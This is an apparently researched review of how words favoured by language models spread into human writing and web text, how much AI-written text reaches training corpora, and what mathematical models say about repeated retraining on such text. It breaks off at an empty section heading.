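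Korean was among the languages in which the words became less common, by 22.2%, but the news data may have ended too early to show the shift. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) followed 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. He extended each word's earlier trend and counted any use above it as excess. He found no sign of change in 2023. The shift began in late 2024, accelerated through 2025 and levelled off in mid-2026. By then the verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with the 5.3% expected from the earlier trend. If the whole excess comes from abstracts that authors ran through a model, at least 16.1% of all abstracts were processed this way. A calculation that uses a set of words instead of one raises this minimum to 33%.

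Three patterns in the Korean data look more like models processing text than like people changing their habits. First, the English abstracts of the same articles had shifted a year earlier, so the change depended on the language of the text and not just on the person. Second, old and new vocabulary tended to appear in different abstracts. Only 7.3% of the 2026 abstracts with one of the rising words also used *salpyeoboda*, a plain verb for "look at", compared with 12.7% of the others. Someone who picks up one new word normally keeps the rest of their vocabulary, although, as Lee notes, an author who had adopted the entire style would produce the same pattern. Third, the favoured words changed along with the models, whereas personal habits don't usually follow model releases. Words typical of the 2024 generation of models were already becoming less common by 2026.

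Words favoured by AI also increasingly appear together in English papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that the correlation between "underscore" and "delve" within a paper rose from near zero (0.018) in 2022 to 0.311 in 2024.

The decline of words that models avoid also suggests that most of the change in academic prose comes from people using models to write. A model that rewrites a paragraph removes words as well as adding them, while a person who picks up "meticulous" can still say "careful". In Korean abstracts, plain verbs such as *araboda* ("look into") fell to a quarter of their expected frequency. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) found that "is" and "are" have been declining in abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, which they attribute to model influence. But Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline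 in podcasts for the words that ChatGPT avoids.

### Whether writing is becoming more alike

People could adopt a few new words without their writing becoming more uniform. The evidence on homogenisation is mixed, and most of it concerns published text. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. It scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and tracked how much the scores varied within each month.

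The variation declined on Reddit, in the local news and in the abstracts after ChatGPT's release. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an immediate shock at the release, but the researchers' own estimates show one only in the local news. The decline was gradual on Reddit. In the abstracts, it began before ChatGPT and became nearly three times as steep afterward. Months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news.

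The researchers also had three models polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In most combinations of model, text and instruction, the polished versions varied less in complexity than the originals, and the significant reductions ranged from 21% to 50%. But when Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, they became slightly more varied, though not significantly.

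This is good evidence that polishing with a model makes texts more alike, but we can learn little from it about people's own habits, because the monthly collections include text that models wrote. The variation could fall even if the writing people do unaided were as varied as before.

Some kinds of writing have not become more uniform. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined the full text of 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. The papers' vocabulary had become more varied. AI-favoured words surged around 2024 and then faded. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the amount they shared was back at its historical level by 2026. בליזובסקי (2026) reports, in *בני אדם לא מתחילים לכתוב כמו ChatGPT*, that two Harvard students compared ten years of people's online writing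 with ChatGPT's answers and found no sign that people were moving toward the chatbot's style. Of the people the students surveyed beforehand, 88% thought that human and machine writing were growing more alike.

These findings need not conflict, because variation in complexity is different from range of vocabulary. They do show, as Han had predicted, that the spread of an AI-favoured word does not always make writing more uniform.

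### Avoiding the words that give AI away

In March and April 2024, several papers named words that ChatGPT overused, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". Geng and Trotta tracked word use in 1.3 million arXiv abstracts and found that the words named in the two most prominent papers began to decline in April, after more than a year of growth. "Delve" declined too, but "significant" kept rising. Geng and Trotta had named "significant" in a paper that had only 11 citations by early 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for the other two. The word is also so common that few readers would take it as a sign of AI.

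Another explanation is that OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reject this as the main cause because the decline had already started. The new model may well have contributed to the decline later. When Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models revise arXiv abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380 and GPT-4o by about 40, while GPT-5 lowered them.

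An author who avoids "delve" may still be using a chatbot and deleting the words that would reveal this. Geng and Trotta showed how easy it is to remove such words by telling GPT-4o mini not to use four well-known examples, which became rarer but did not disappear. So the decline of these words in print, like their rise, doesn't establish whether people's own wording has changed.

The evidence from speech is again clearer. In podcasts, the gap between "delve" and its control, an estimate of how often speakers would have used the word without ChatGPT, peaked around mid-2024. By the last six months of data, the word was 15% below its control in science and technology, 11% below in education, 30% below in business and 35% below in the general sample. Speakers must therefore have given up a word they would otherwise have used. In the general sample, "delve" had hardly risen, so the backlash was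 larger than the uptake. The general-sample estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −57% to −7%, and the researchers had not predicted the reversal. Still, a developer who tried to promote a word could make it rarer than before.

This supports Han's prediction that words the public recognises as AI-like are more likely to stall or reverse. But a mention in a research paper is apparently not enough to stall a word. The spring 2024 papers also listed "meticulous" and "showcasing", and podcasters have kept saying "meticulous" and "showcase". Unlike those words, "delve" was widely discussed on social media and in the press. Nobody has published a proper test, which would compare many words that models favour equally but that the public recognises as AI-like to different degrees.

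Avoiding words associated with models also does social harm. Yakura and colleagues point out that models help non-native speakers write formal English, and that these writers may now seem less competent if they use a word such as "delve". Writers who want to seem human therefore have a reason to keep revising their wording, and a model trained on the revised text could learn to imitate it.

Mezeklieva turned this race into an experiment. One participant edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human writing, the next edited the result, and so on along a chain. They competed against a simulated language model that had supposedly learned from all the earlier edits. Participants never ran out of ideas before a chain's planned end. The vocabulary became steadily less varied, but sentence complexity showed no consistent change. Groups that use language to set themselves apart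 often invent new words, but these participants simplified the wording.

The participants themselves judged whether an edit made the text seem more human, so the experiment does not show that other readers would agree or that a real model would fail to adapt. It does suggest that people can make their writing less varied by avoiding a model's style as well as by copying it.

### Lasting changes and who intended them

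The best evidence that uptake can last comes from the words "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase". Podcasters were still using them more than the controls predict nearly two years after GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 in the free version of ChatGPT in May 2024. Yakura and colleagues also found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that had marked the earlier models. At least some uptake has therefore continued after the model that probably started it was replaced. It is less clear how far speakers are keeping these words in use on their own, because people still read older model-written text and use other companies' models. The evidence also covers only a few words and only people who appear on English-language podcasts.

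If such words persist, a developer may be unable to reverse a change in usage by changing its model. "Delve" rose and fell in speech after it rose and fell in OpenAI's models, which fits Han's prediction of a lag in both directions. So far, the three lasting words fit the prediction only in their rise.

There is no sign that any developer intended the rises seen in podcasts, news or Korean abstracts. OpenAI came closest to a deliberate change when its later models stopped favouring "delve", which Yakura and colleagues describe as a reaction to the attention the word had received. To separate the effect of such a change from the effect of publicity, researchers would need a word that a developer had dropped before the word drew public attention.

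## How much model-written text reaches training corpora

Measurements from 2026 put the AI-written share of English-language web pages somewhere between a tenth and a third. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a much higher forecast from a 2022 Europol report, which expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026. The share in training corpora may differ from the share on the web, because developers discard most of the pages they collect and many now add large amounts of text that models wrote for training.

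### Counting pages

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive is a major source of training text. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). The researchers counted pages scoring at least 0.2, which made up 10% of the sample in July 2026.

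The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, ran some of the same snapshots through Pangram's commercial detector and got very low figures for those years, so most of the 1% are probably false positives. An error of that size hardly affects the overall 10%, but it matters much more for .edu and .gov sites, where the detector flagged only about 1% of pages in 2026. On .gov sites that was five pages out of 669, too few to show whether AI text has increased there.

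Old pages lower the overall figure. Among pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a machine-readable date, and these aren't a random sample.

A larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Its estimate for pages entirely in English was 33%, more than three times Pew's figure for the previous month, although both teams relied mainly on the same detector.

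Some of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues allowed for AI pages that the detector misses. If it flags a share *f* of all pages, wrongly flags a share *e* of human pages and catches a share *c* of AI pages, then:

true share = (*f* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

In tests, the detector caught 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts. Putting that rate into the formula with Pew's 10% and 1% gives 12.6%, which still leaves most of the gap. The two teams set the detector's threshold differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They also had to estimate how the detector's accuracy had changed since 2022 without labelled web pages to check against. Their second detector was little better than chance on web pages, so it can't have helped much. The true share for English is hard to estimate precisely, but it is probably between an eighth and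 a third.

The studies agree more about where model-written text appears. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by centrality, based on how many other well-linked sites link to them. Models had written or edited 11.6% of pages on the roughly 900 most central sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses and personal sites. The two least central groups had about 70% of all pages and accounted for 79% of the increase in such pages since 2021. Their share was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

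Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest recent estimate, about 50%. It is higher because it counts only new articles, which excludes older articles and pages such as online shops and company home pages. Graphite selected 55,400 English articles and listicles of at least 100 words and grouped them by publication date. The share written mainly by AI reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, included other kinds of page and found that 35% of new English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

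| Source | What it counts | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
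| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The AI-written share of the whole web may still be rising, even though Graphite found that the share among articles has levelled off. Suppose a fraction *r* of the web's pages are replaced each year and models write a share *q* of the replacements. The overall share *s* then changes by *r* × (*q* − *s*) a year. If a fifth of pages are replaced each year and models write half of the replacements, a web that is 10% AI-written gains 8 percentage points in a year, and one that is 24% AI-written gains about 5. Growth should therefore slow, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up, from 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. Perhaps other kinds of page are catching up with articles, or site owners are using models to rewrite old pages. Graphite suspects that the share among articles levelled off because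 publishers found that AI articles do badly in search results.

### What the web's word counts show

Bestvater and colleagues also counted signs of AI writing on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. The combined rate of 27 AI-favoured words and phrases, including "delve", "crucial" and "showcase", rose from 11.9 to 26.0. But that rate had already reached 25.7 by the first half of 2024 and has changed little since, while the share of .com pages that the detector flagged grew from 3.8% to 9.4%.

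The early rise in vocabulary is suspicious because the rate jumped by 79% between the first and second halves of 2023, when the detector still flagged fewer than 3% of .com pages. The rate for the first half may be an unreliable baseline, since it covers only pages published in the months just after ChatGPT's release. From the second half of 2023 onward, use of the vocabulary rose by 21% and use of em dashes rose by 166%.

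The vocabulary could have levelled off because newer models have stopped using words such as "delve" and "intricate", or because people delete these words before they publish. The list also includes "key" and "significant", which are so common that they could hide a fall in rarer words. Like other counts of published text, these counts mix human and AI writing, and removing pages flagged by detectors wouldn't reliably separate the two. Detectors rely on patterns of wording, so they may be more likely to flag someone who has picked up a model's style.

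Em dashes are still becoming more common on the web, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have cut their latest models' use of them. This suggests that web text lags behind the models. Pages written by earlier models remain online, so a developer who collects web text now will also collect text that uses the dash more than the latest models do.

### From a web page to a corpus

*Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) describes the usual ways of preparing web text: filtering with simple rules or trained classifiers, removing duplicates, and weighting some documents more heavily. Each can change the share of AI text in the training data.

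Building a training corpus from the web starts with a crawler, such as Common Crawl's. Common Crawl snapshots average about 2.7 billion pages, and Visokay and colleagues found that 58% of pages had enough text to analyse. The crawler can't collect text behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block it, which excludes many of the big social media platforms. Deduplication then removes repeated text, such as a press release posted on hundreds of sites. It is probably less effective against AI text, because a model can write hundreds of articles on the same subject without repeating itself word for word.

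Quality filters remove far more. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering behind two well-known English corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, removed 90% of the data. When so little survives, the AI share of the filtered text can depend more on which pages the filter keeps than on how much AI text is on the web. Suppose models wrote 24% of pages and a filter keeps one human page in ten. The AI share rises to 39% if the filter keeps one AI page in five, and falls to 14% if it keeps one in twenty.

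There is some reason to think that current filters favour tidy explanations like a chatbot's. An earlier project, BLOOM, looked for text "written by humans for humans" and excluded spam and pages designed to rank well in search, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). DCLM's filter instead learned what good text looks like from model-written instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, according to *Gaperon* (2025). FineWeb-Edu's filter relies on a Llama 3 model's scores for educational quality. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the filter for Llama 3's own training data learned from scores from Llama 2.

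Ordinary filtering does not reliably keep AI text out of training corpora. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) runs model-written social media comments through a curation process inspired by IBM's and NVIDIA's, and concludes that the comments can be useful for pretraining.

A developer could instead run an AI detector on every page. When Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram, it processed about 30 texts a second. At that speed, checking the 1.6 billion usable pages in an average snapshot would take about 600 days on one machine, or about a day on 600 machines, which a large company could afford.

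The detector's mistakes are a bigger problem. At the error rates that Visokay and colleagues report, removing every flagged page would cut the AI share of English-only text from 33% to about 12%, but would also remove 4.5% of the human pages. Outside English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests, so the share would fall from 17% to about 11.5%. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that combine English with another language. Pangram's newer commercial detector did much better, flagging 2 of 20,100 old pages and catching 71% of the non-English AI text. A developer willing to pay for it could remove much of the pasted text.

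Finally, developers choose how much each source contributes to the training corpus. They can reduce the share of AI text by drawing more heavily on central sites, universities and government bodies, or on text from before ChatGPT, but this also makes the corpus less representative of how people write now.

### Text that developers have models write

Developers fully control the text they generate for pretraining, usually called synthetic text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call it a standard component of training. They attribute its spread to a shortage of usable text, since existing corpora already cover most of what crawlers can reach.

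The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures. DatologyAI prepared a corpus of 20 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) for Trinity Large. It generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. It chose good pages and had models turn them into questions and answers, make their tone more instructional or pack the information more densely. If all the synthetic text went into the corpus, it made up about 40%, compared with the 24% of web pages that Visokay and colleagues attribute to AI. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from this corpus.

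Other developers have gone further. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a model to rewrite pages that quality filters rejected, then mixing the results with web text in equal parts. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic corpus generated from just 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

Niklaus and colleagues tested which kinds of rewriting work best by training many small models on an even mix of synthetic and web text. They scored each model on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Training on DCLM's web text alone gave 13.8. Rewriting pages as maths problems raised the score to 15.3 and rewriting them as tables raised it to 14.8, but rewriting them in the formal English of Wikipedia lowered it to 13.1. A rewriting model with only one billion parameters did as well as much larger ones.

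They also found that mixtures did better than synthetic text alone, and SYNTH scored only 10.0 in their comparison. *It's All Training*, by contrast, reports that a model trained on SYNTH scored more than ten points higher than one of the same size trained on web text, even after post-training. Differences in the tests and the amount of training may explain the disagreement. Either way, developers can now train a small model without web text.

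Synthetic text gives a developer an unusually direct way to influence wording. A developer could tell the rewriting model to use "careful" instead of "meticulous" across trillions of tokens. But the developers described here choose their instructions to improve test scores, and post-training can later change the trained model's wording again. The rewriting model presumably also adds its own habits, so a developer that uses another company's model may unintentionally import that company's preferences.

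### Watermarks and labels

Developers could exclude AI text more easily if it carried a reliable mark. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves before each word, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them, the favoured half. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, give or take 7. Finding 130 would be strong evidence of the watermark.

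Only someone with the key can test for the watermark, so a company can recognise its own model's text more easily than a competitor's. Paraphrasing or translating the text replaces many of the words and weakens the signal. People who run a model on their own computers can also leave the watermark out.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which probably includes tidying an abstract. China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

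These duties help corpus builders only if the marks survive. Copying a paragraph into a new document loses the metadata, and a developer who extracts the plain text of a web page loses it too unless they read it first. Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easily circumvented and doubt that such mandates will be adequate. They suggest verifying human authorship cryptographically instead. That could show who signed a text, but proving that the signer hadn't retyped a chatbot's answer would be much harder.

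### Small languages and everyday speech

The share of machine-written text can be far higher in a small language than in English, because people have written so much less in it. If speakers have published 2,000 web pages and one website operator adds 8,000 machine-translated ones, 80% of the web pages in that language are machine-translated. Vanmassenhove cites research from 2024 showing that a substantial part of the multilingual web is machine-translated. Translation systems also favour common forms. In French, for example, they overuse the masculine *président* for "president" at the expense of the feminine *présidente*.

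Wikipedia can make the problem worse. Corpus builders often treat it as an example of good writing, but its editions vary widely. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has about six million articles. A bot created most of them by filling in templates from databases. A developer who favours Wikipedia as a source of human-written Cebuano would mainly get the bot's few sentence patterns.

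The available estimates provide little information about these languages. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of pages with no English at 17%, but more than half of the non-English pages they sampled were in languages they could not test their detector on. They also treated pages from before 2022 as human-written, so their method isn't designed to count older machine translations. Large synthetic corpora don't provide the missing information either. The multilingual part of Arcee's corpus targeted 14 major languages, including Spanish, Hindi and Bengali.

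Everyday speech is scarce in training corpora in every language. Most conversation leaves no written record, and much of the rest is in private messages and apps that crawlers can't reach. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), only 2.7% of web data is conversational. Words that people pick up from a chatbot and use only in conversation therefore have few ways back into training data other than transcripts. Developers can make up for the shortage by having models write conversations, but these are a model's imitation of how people talk.

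## What repeated retraining does to a developer's choice

A developer that has given its model a preferred wording will eventually train a successor, partly on text that people wrote after reading the first model's output. Simple mathematical models of this loop suggest that the developer's wording lasts only if the developer imposes it again on each successor. A successor that only learns from the public returns to the wording the public originally preferred. This return can be slow, and it may be incomplete if people's preferences change in the meantime.

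### Losing words by chance

A rare word can disappear from the loop even if nobody prefers another word. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies a loop in which a simple model learns from a corpus and writes new text, which replaces some or all of the old text before the next round. If a word has frequency *p* and the model writes a batch of *M* words, drawing each one independently, the chance that the word is missing from the batch is:

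(1 − *p*)^*M*

A word that occurs once in a million words is about a third as common as "delve" was among podcasters before 2022. It is missing from about 90% of batches of 100,000 words and about 37% of batches of a million. If a batch without the word replaces the whole corpus, and the model can only produce words in its training data, the word never comes back.

The same mathematics describes how gene variants die out by chance in a small population. On average, this drift leaves a word as frequent after a round of retraining as before it, but the random changes accumulate until the word has either vanished or replaced its alternatives. Riis proves that a wording that fills *k* of the *M* places in a corpus eventually vanishes with probability 1 − *k*/*M*. Replacing only part of the corpus in each round delays the outcome but doesn't change the odds.

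Riis also ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, about four million words, using a model that generated each word based on the previous two. After 12 rounds of complete replacement, 47% of Doyle's vocabulary remained, but only 21% of his three-word sequences did. When each round replaced a quarter of the text, 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences survived. Phrases are lost more easily than words, and a model that has lost a distinctive phrase uses more generic ones instead.

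Chance hardly affects how often ordinary words appear in a frontier corpus. In one the size of Trinity Large's, a once-in-a-million word would occur 17 million times, and chance would typically change the count by about 4,000, or 0.02%. Real words cluster by topic, so this calculation somewhat understates the risk. Chance matters more in a small language, whose entire public record may be shorter than Doyle's fiction, and in the small sets of example answers that developers reuse in post-training. A large corpus doesn't protect rare wording when a system excludes the least likely words at each step, as many do, because this makes such wording less frequent on average.

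Drift can also standardise a language without anyone choosing the standard. In a pilot test, Riis added rare spelling variants to Jane Austen's prose and ran the retraining loop. The variants became rarer and the usual spellings more common, but some of Austen's own rare words also disappeared.

### Selection and the value of human text

Selection favours particular wordings, and a larger corpus does not weaken this effect. Suppose "meticulous" fills 10% of the places where "careful" would also work, and publishers, search engines and quality filters together keep text containing it 5% more often. Its odds then rise by 5% each round, and its share reaches about 15% after ten rounds. If the choice between the two words comes up a million times in the corpus, chance would typically move the share by only 0.1 percentage points over the same ten rounds.

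Riis's result on selection concerns the structure of text, not single words. When people and models publish whatever is statistically usual, the corpus settles into what he calls a shallow state, where looking further ahead no longer helps a model predict or write the text. Longer patterns can survive when publication depends on quality, correctness or novelty. A test can decide whether code or a proof is correct, but in open-ended prose, Riis notes, selection may only reinforce what editors and readers already favour. His theorems apply to models that work from counts of short word sequences, and he does not claim that large language models obey them exactly. Still, any model that learns to predict the next word from published text inherits the effects of how that text was selected.

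Much of the research on such loops concerns model collapse, a progressive decline in models that learn from earlier models' output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic text, and developers can mitigate it by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing the human text. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the total, so its errors do less damage.

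Researchers disagree about whether mixing in human text is enough to prevent model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate and the share of human data remains high, but it also cites a result in which collapse persists despite mixing. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data, so a model that has stopped getting worse may still count as collapsed.

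Keeping human text in the training data protects rare words, but it also makes it harder for a developer to change the language, because each new model relearns the old usage from that text. Other remedies, such as retraining only on answers that people prefer, are more compatible with steering. However, *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that these remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. A company that collects pages from the public web often has none of these advantages.

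Learners' biases can matter more than the text they start from. *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (Griffiths and Kalish) analyses chains in which each learner learns a language from the previous one. Every learner starts with a prior, a set of expectations about which languages are likely, and updates it on the evidence by the rules of probability. The chain converges to the prior, so the learners' expectations eventually determine the language, whatever the first speaker's usage was. If each learner hears 90 examples and has a prior worth 10 examples, the first speaker's influence shrinks by a tenth at each step, and about 35% is left after ten steps.

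This result depends on learners sampling languages in proportion to their probability. If they always pick the most probable language instead, the chain amplifies their biases. The basic lesson still applies to language models, where what a developer builds into every new model should outlast what the developer put into the first model's text.

### Holding the target or letting it go

People have preferences of their own, which also pull on the loop. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model people and a language model that keep influencing each other. For a single variant, let *r* be the rate at which people would use it if left to themselves, *p* the rate at which they do use it, and *q* the rate at which the model uses it. The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how far people conform to the model. In each round, people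 move a fraction *α* of the way towards a blend of their own preference and the model's wording:

new *p* = (1 − *α*) × *p* + *α* × [(1 − *λ*) × *r* + *λ* × *q*]

If the developer keeps the model at its starting rate *q*₀, people stop changing when the new *p* equals the old one. Then *α* cancels out, which means that it affects only how fast people get there, and they settle at:

*p* = (1 − *λ*) × *r* + *λ* × *q*₀

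Suppose people prefer to use a variant 10% of the time, the developer's target is 60%, and *λ* is 0.3. People settle at 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, and they stay there for as long as the developer holds every new model to 60%.

Now suppose that each new model learns from what people write:

new *q* = *β* × *q* + (1 − *β*) × *p*

Here *β* is the weight of the old model's wording and is unrelated to the penalty weight *β* in preference learning. The model stops changing only when *q* equals *p*. Replacing *q*₀ with *p* in the earlier result gives *p* = (1 − *λ*) × *r* + *λ* × *p*, which simplifies to *p* = *r*. This does not depend on the starting rate *q*₀, so people and models both end up at 10% whether the developer starts at 60%, 90% or zero.

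Usage returns quickly toward 10% if the old model has no weight and people adjust fully before each new release. People use the variant 25% of the time with the first model, then 14.5%, 11.4% and 10.4% with its successors. With each new model, the excess over 10% shrinks to three-tenths of its previous size.

A developer could also retrain on public text but push each new model part of the way back to the target, for instance by applying the same reward again. Thejaswi and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their equations extend to it easily. If the target and public usage have equal weight, the model's rate is the average of 60% and *p*. Solving this together with the equation for people gives about 39% for the model and 19% for people. The table also shows the result if the target has only a tenth of the weight.

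| Training of each new model | Model settles at | People settle at |
|---|---|---|
| Held to the target | 60% | 25% |
| Half target, half public usage (extension) | 39% | 19% |
| One-tenth target, the rest public usage (extension) | 17% | 12% |
| Follows public usage | 10% | 10% |

A developer can have a lasting effect without complete control, but only if it keeps intervening. Companies have the means to do this, though the phrases most typical of earlier models have tended to disappear from later ones.

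When people have different preferences, a model that follows the public settles at a weighted average of them. The average gives more weight to people who contribute more training text and to people who conform less. If half the training text comes from people who prefer 10% and have a *λ* of 0.3, and the other half from people who prefer 20% and have a *λ* of 0.8, the model settles at 12.2%, much closer to the 10% preferred by the group that conforms less. A developer can shift this average by choosing its sources, but it can't raise the rate above the highest that any group already prefers.

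Retraining on public text restores the average but not the variety. If two people prefer 5% and 15% and both have a *λ* of 0.3, they end up 7 percentage points apart instead of 10, whether the developer holds the model to a target or lets it follow the public. In simulations where people conformed to different degrees, retraining left even less variety than a fixed model did. A developer can therefore make people write more alike without moving them in a direction it chose. Personalised models weaken this effect. If each person's model learned only from that person, the gap would return to 10 points.

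### How strongly people conform

A *λ* of 0.3 is probably high. In the later test of the picture-guessing experiment by Yakura and colleagues, players who used either word of a pair chose the chatbot's about 72% of the time, whereas unaffected players should have chosen each word equally often. That makes *λ* about 0.43, but this is a high estimate because it covers only the few minutes after an unusually intense exposure.

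The podcast data suggest a far smaller number. "Delve" rose 44% above its control in science and technology shows. If ChatGPT used the word a hundred times as often as podcasters did, which seems a cautious guess, *λ* was 0.44 ÷ 99, or less than half of 1%. At that level, a developer that held every model to the 60% target would move people from 10% to about 10.2%. The estimate is crude because it averages over speakers who rarely used ChatGPT, and some people may still have been adjusting when the word became notorious. Even so, the effect of holding a target could be much smaller than the worked example suggests.

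People also have some say over *λ*. Thejaswi and colleagues treat it as a choice that depends on the reward for sounding like the model (*b*), the value a writer places on standing out (*θ*), and the cost of departing from their own style (*c*). When *b* is larger than *θ*, the writer's best choice is:

*λ* = (*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*)

With *b* at 3 and the others at 1, each writer chooses a *λ* of two-thirds, although the group would be better off at one-half. This happens because each writer ignores how their own distinctiveness makes it easier for others to stand out. The result assumes that writers differ from the model in unrelated ways, which keeps the algebra simple.

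If readers start to see a word as a sign of machine writing, the reward *b* falls and so does *λ*. Because *λ* stays between 0 and 1, the worst outcome in this model is that people ignore the chatbot and return to their own preference. But podcasters went further with "delve" and used it less than its control predicted. The equations cannot describe people who move away from a chatbot's wording, so they leave out one of the main risks for a developer that promotes a word.

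### Old model text slows the return

The weight *β* does not affect where people and models end up, as long as it is less than 1, but it can greatly affect how long they take. If people adjust fully between releases, the part of the excess that survives each retraining is:

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *λ*

When people paste an old model's text onto the web, it has the same effect as deliberate retention, because it carries that model's rate directly into the next corpus. Models wrote or edited about a quarter of web pages in 2026. If all of that text came from the developer's previous model, *β* would be about 0.24 and each retraining would preserve 47% of the excess. Even then, the developer's wording would fade within a few generations of models.

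Heavier retention makes the excess last much longer. At a *β* of 0.9, 93% of the excess survives each retraining, so halving it takes nearly ten retrainings, or almost a decade for a company that pretrains a new model every year. At 0.99, halving it would take that company about a century. At 1, the new model copies the old one's wording and public usage has no effect, so the excess never shrinks.

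A company could approach this limit by generating most of its new corpus with its previous model. This would preserve its chosen wording, along with the old model's accidental habits, such as frequent mentions of goblins. But with any *β* below 1, the target eventually disappears, whereas applying the target again, even with a one-tenth weight, keeps people's usage above 10% permanently.

### If people's preferences change

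All of these results assume that *r*, what people would prefer without a model's influence, stays fixed even if the model changes how they write. There are reasons to doubt this. Players in the picture-guessing experiment came away preferring the chatbot's words. Podcasters have also kept saying "meticulous", though its use should have been falling if preferences were fixed and the only influence were OpenAI's newer models, which no longer overuse most of the words that earlier models did. The backlash against "delve" suggests that preferences can also turn against a word.

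This evidence is inconclusive because the experiment was so short and podcasters have other influences. The effect of model text is harder to determine for people who learn to write surrounded by it and have no earlier preference to return to.

A further extension of the equations, also not in the work of Thejaswi and colleagues, adds turnover among readers. Suppose newcomers replace 2% of readers each year and prefer the variant at the rate they meet it in their reading, a fifth of which comes from models. Everything else is as before: a 10% preference, a 60% target and a *λ* of 0.3.

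If the developer holds every model to the target, people's average preference for the variant eventually rises to the full 60% the developer wanted, instead of settling at 25%. It keeps rising because newcomers encounter the variant more often than the people they replace preferred to use it. But preferences take about 78 years to move halfway to the target, and no company has kept a stylistic preference in its models for even a tenth of that time.

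If yearly models follow the public instead, the developer's original choice still has a permanent effect. The model's preference falls back to the public's level, but the newcomers who learned from it keep a slightly higher preference and pass it on. If no old model text is retained, everyone settles at about 10.6% instead of 10%. With *β* at 0.9, the model stays above public usage for much longer, more newcomers learn from it, and everyone settles at about 15.6%. Retention can thus make a temporary choice partly permanent. These figures depend on invented inputs, and with a *λ* as low as the podcasts suggest, people would change more slowly.

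### Several developers at once

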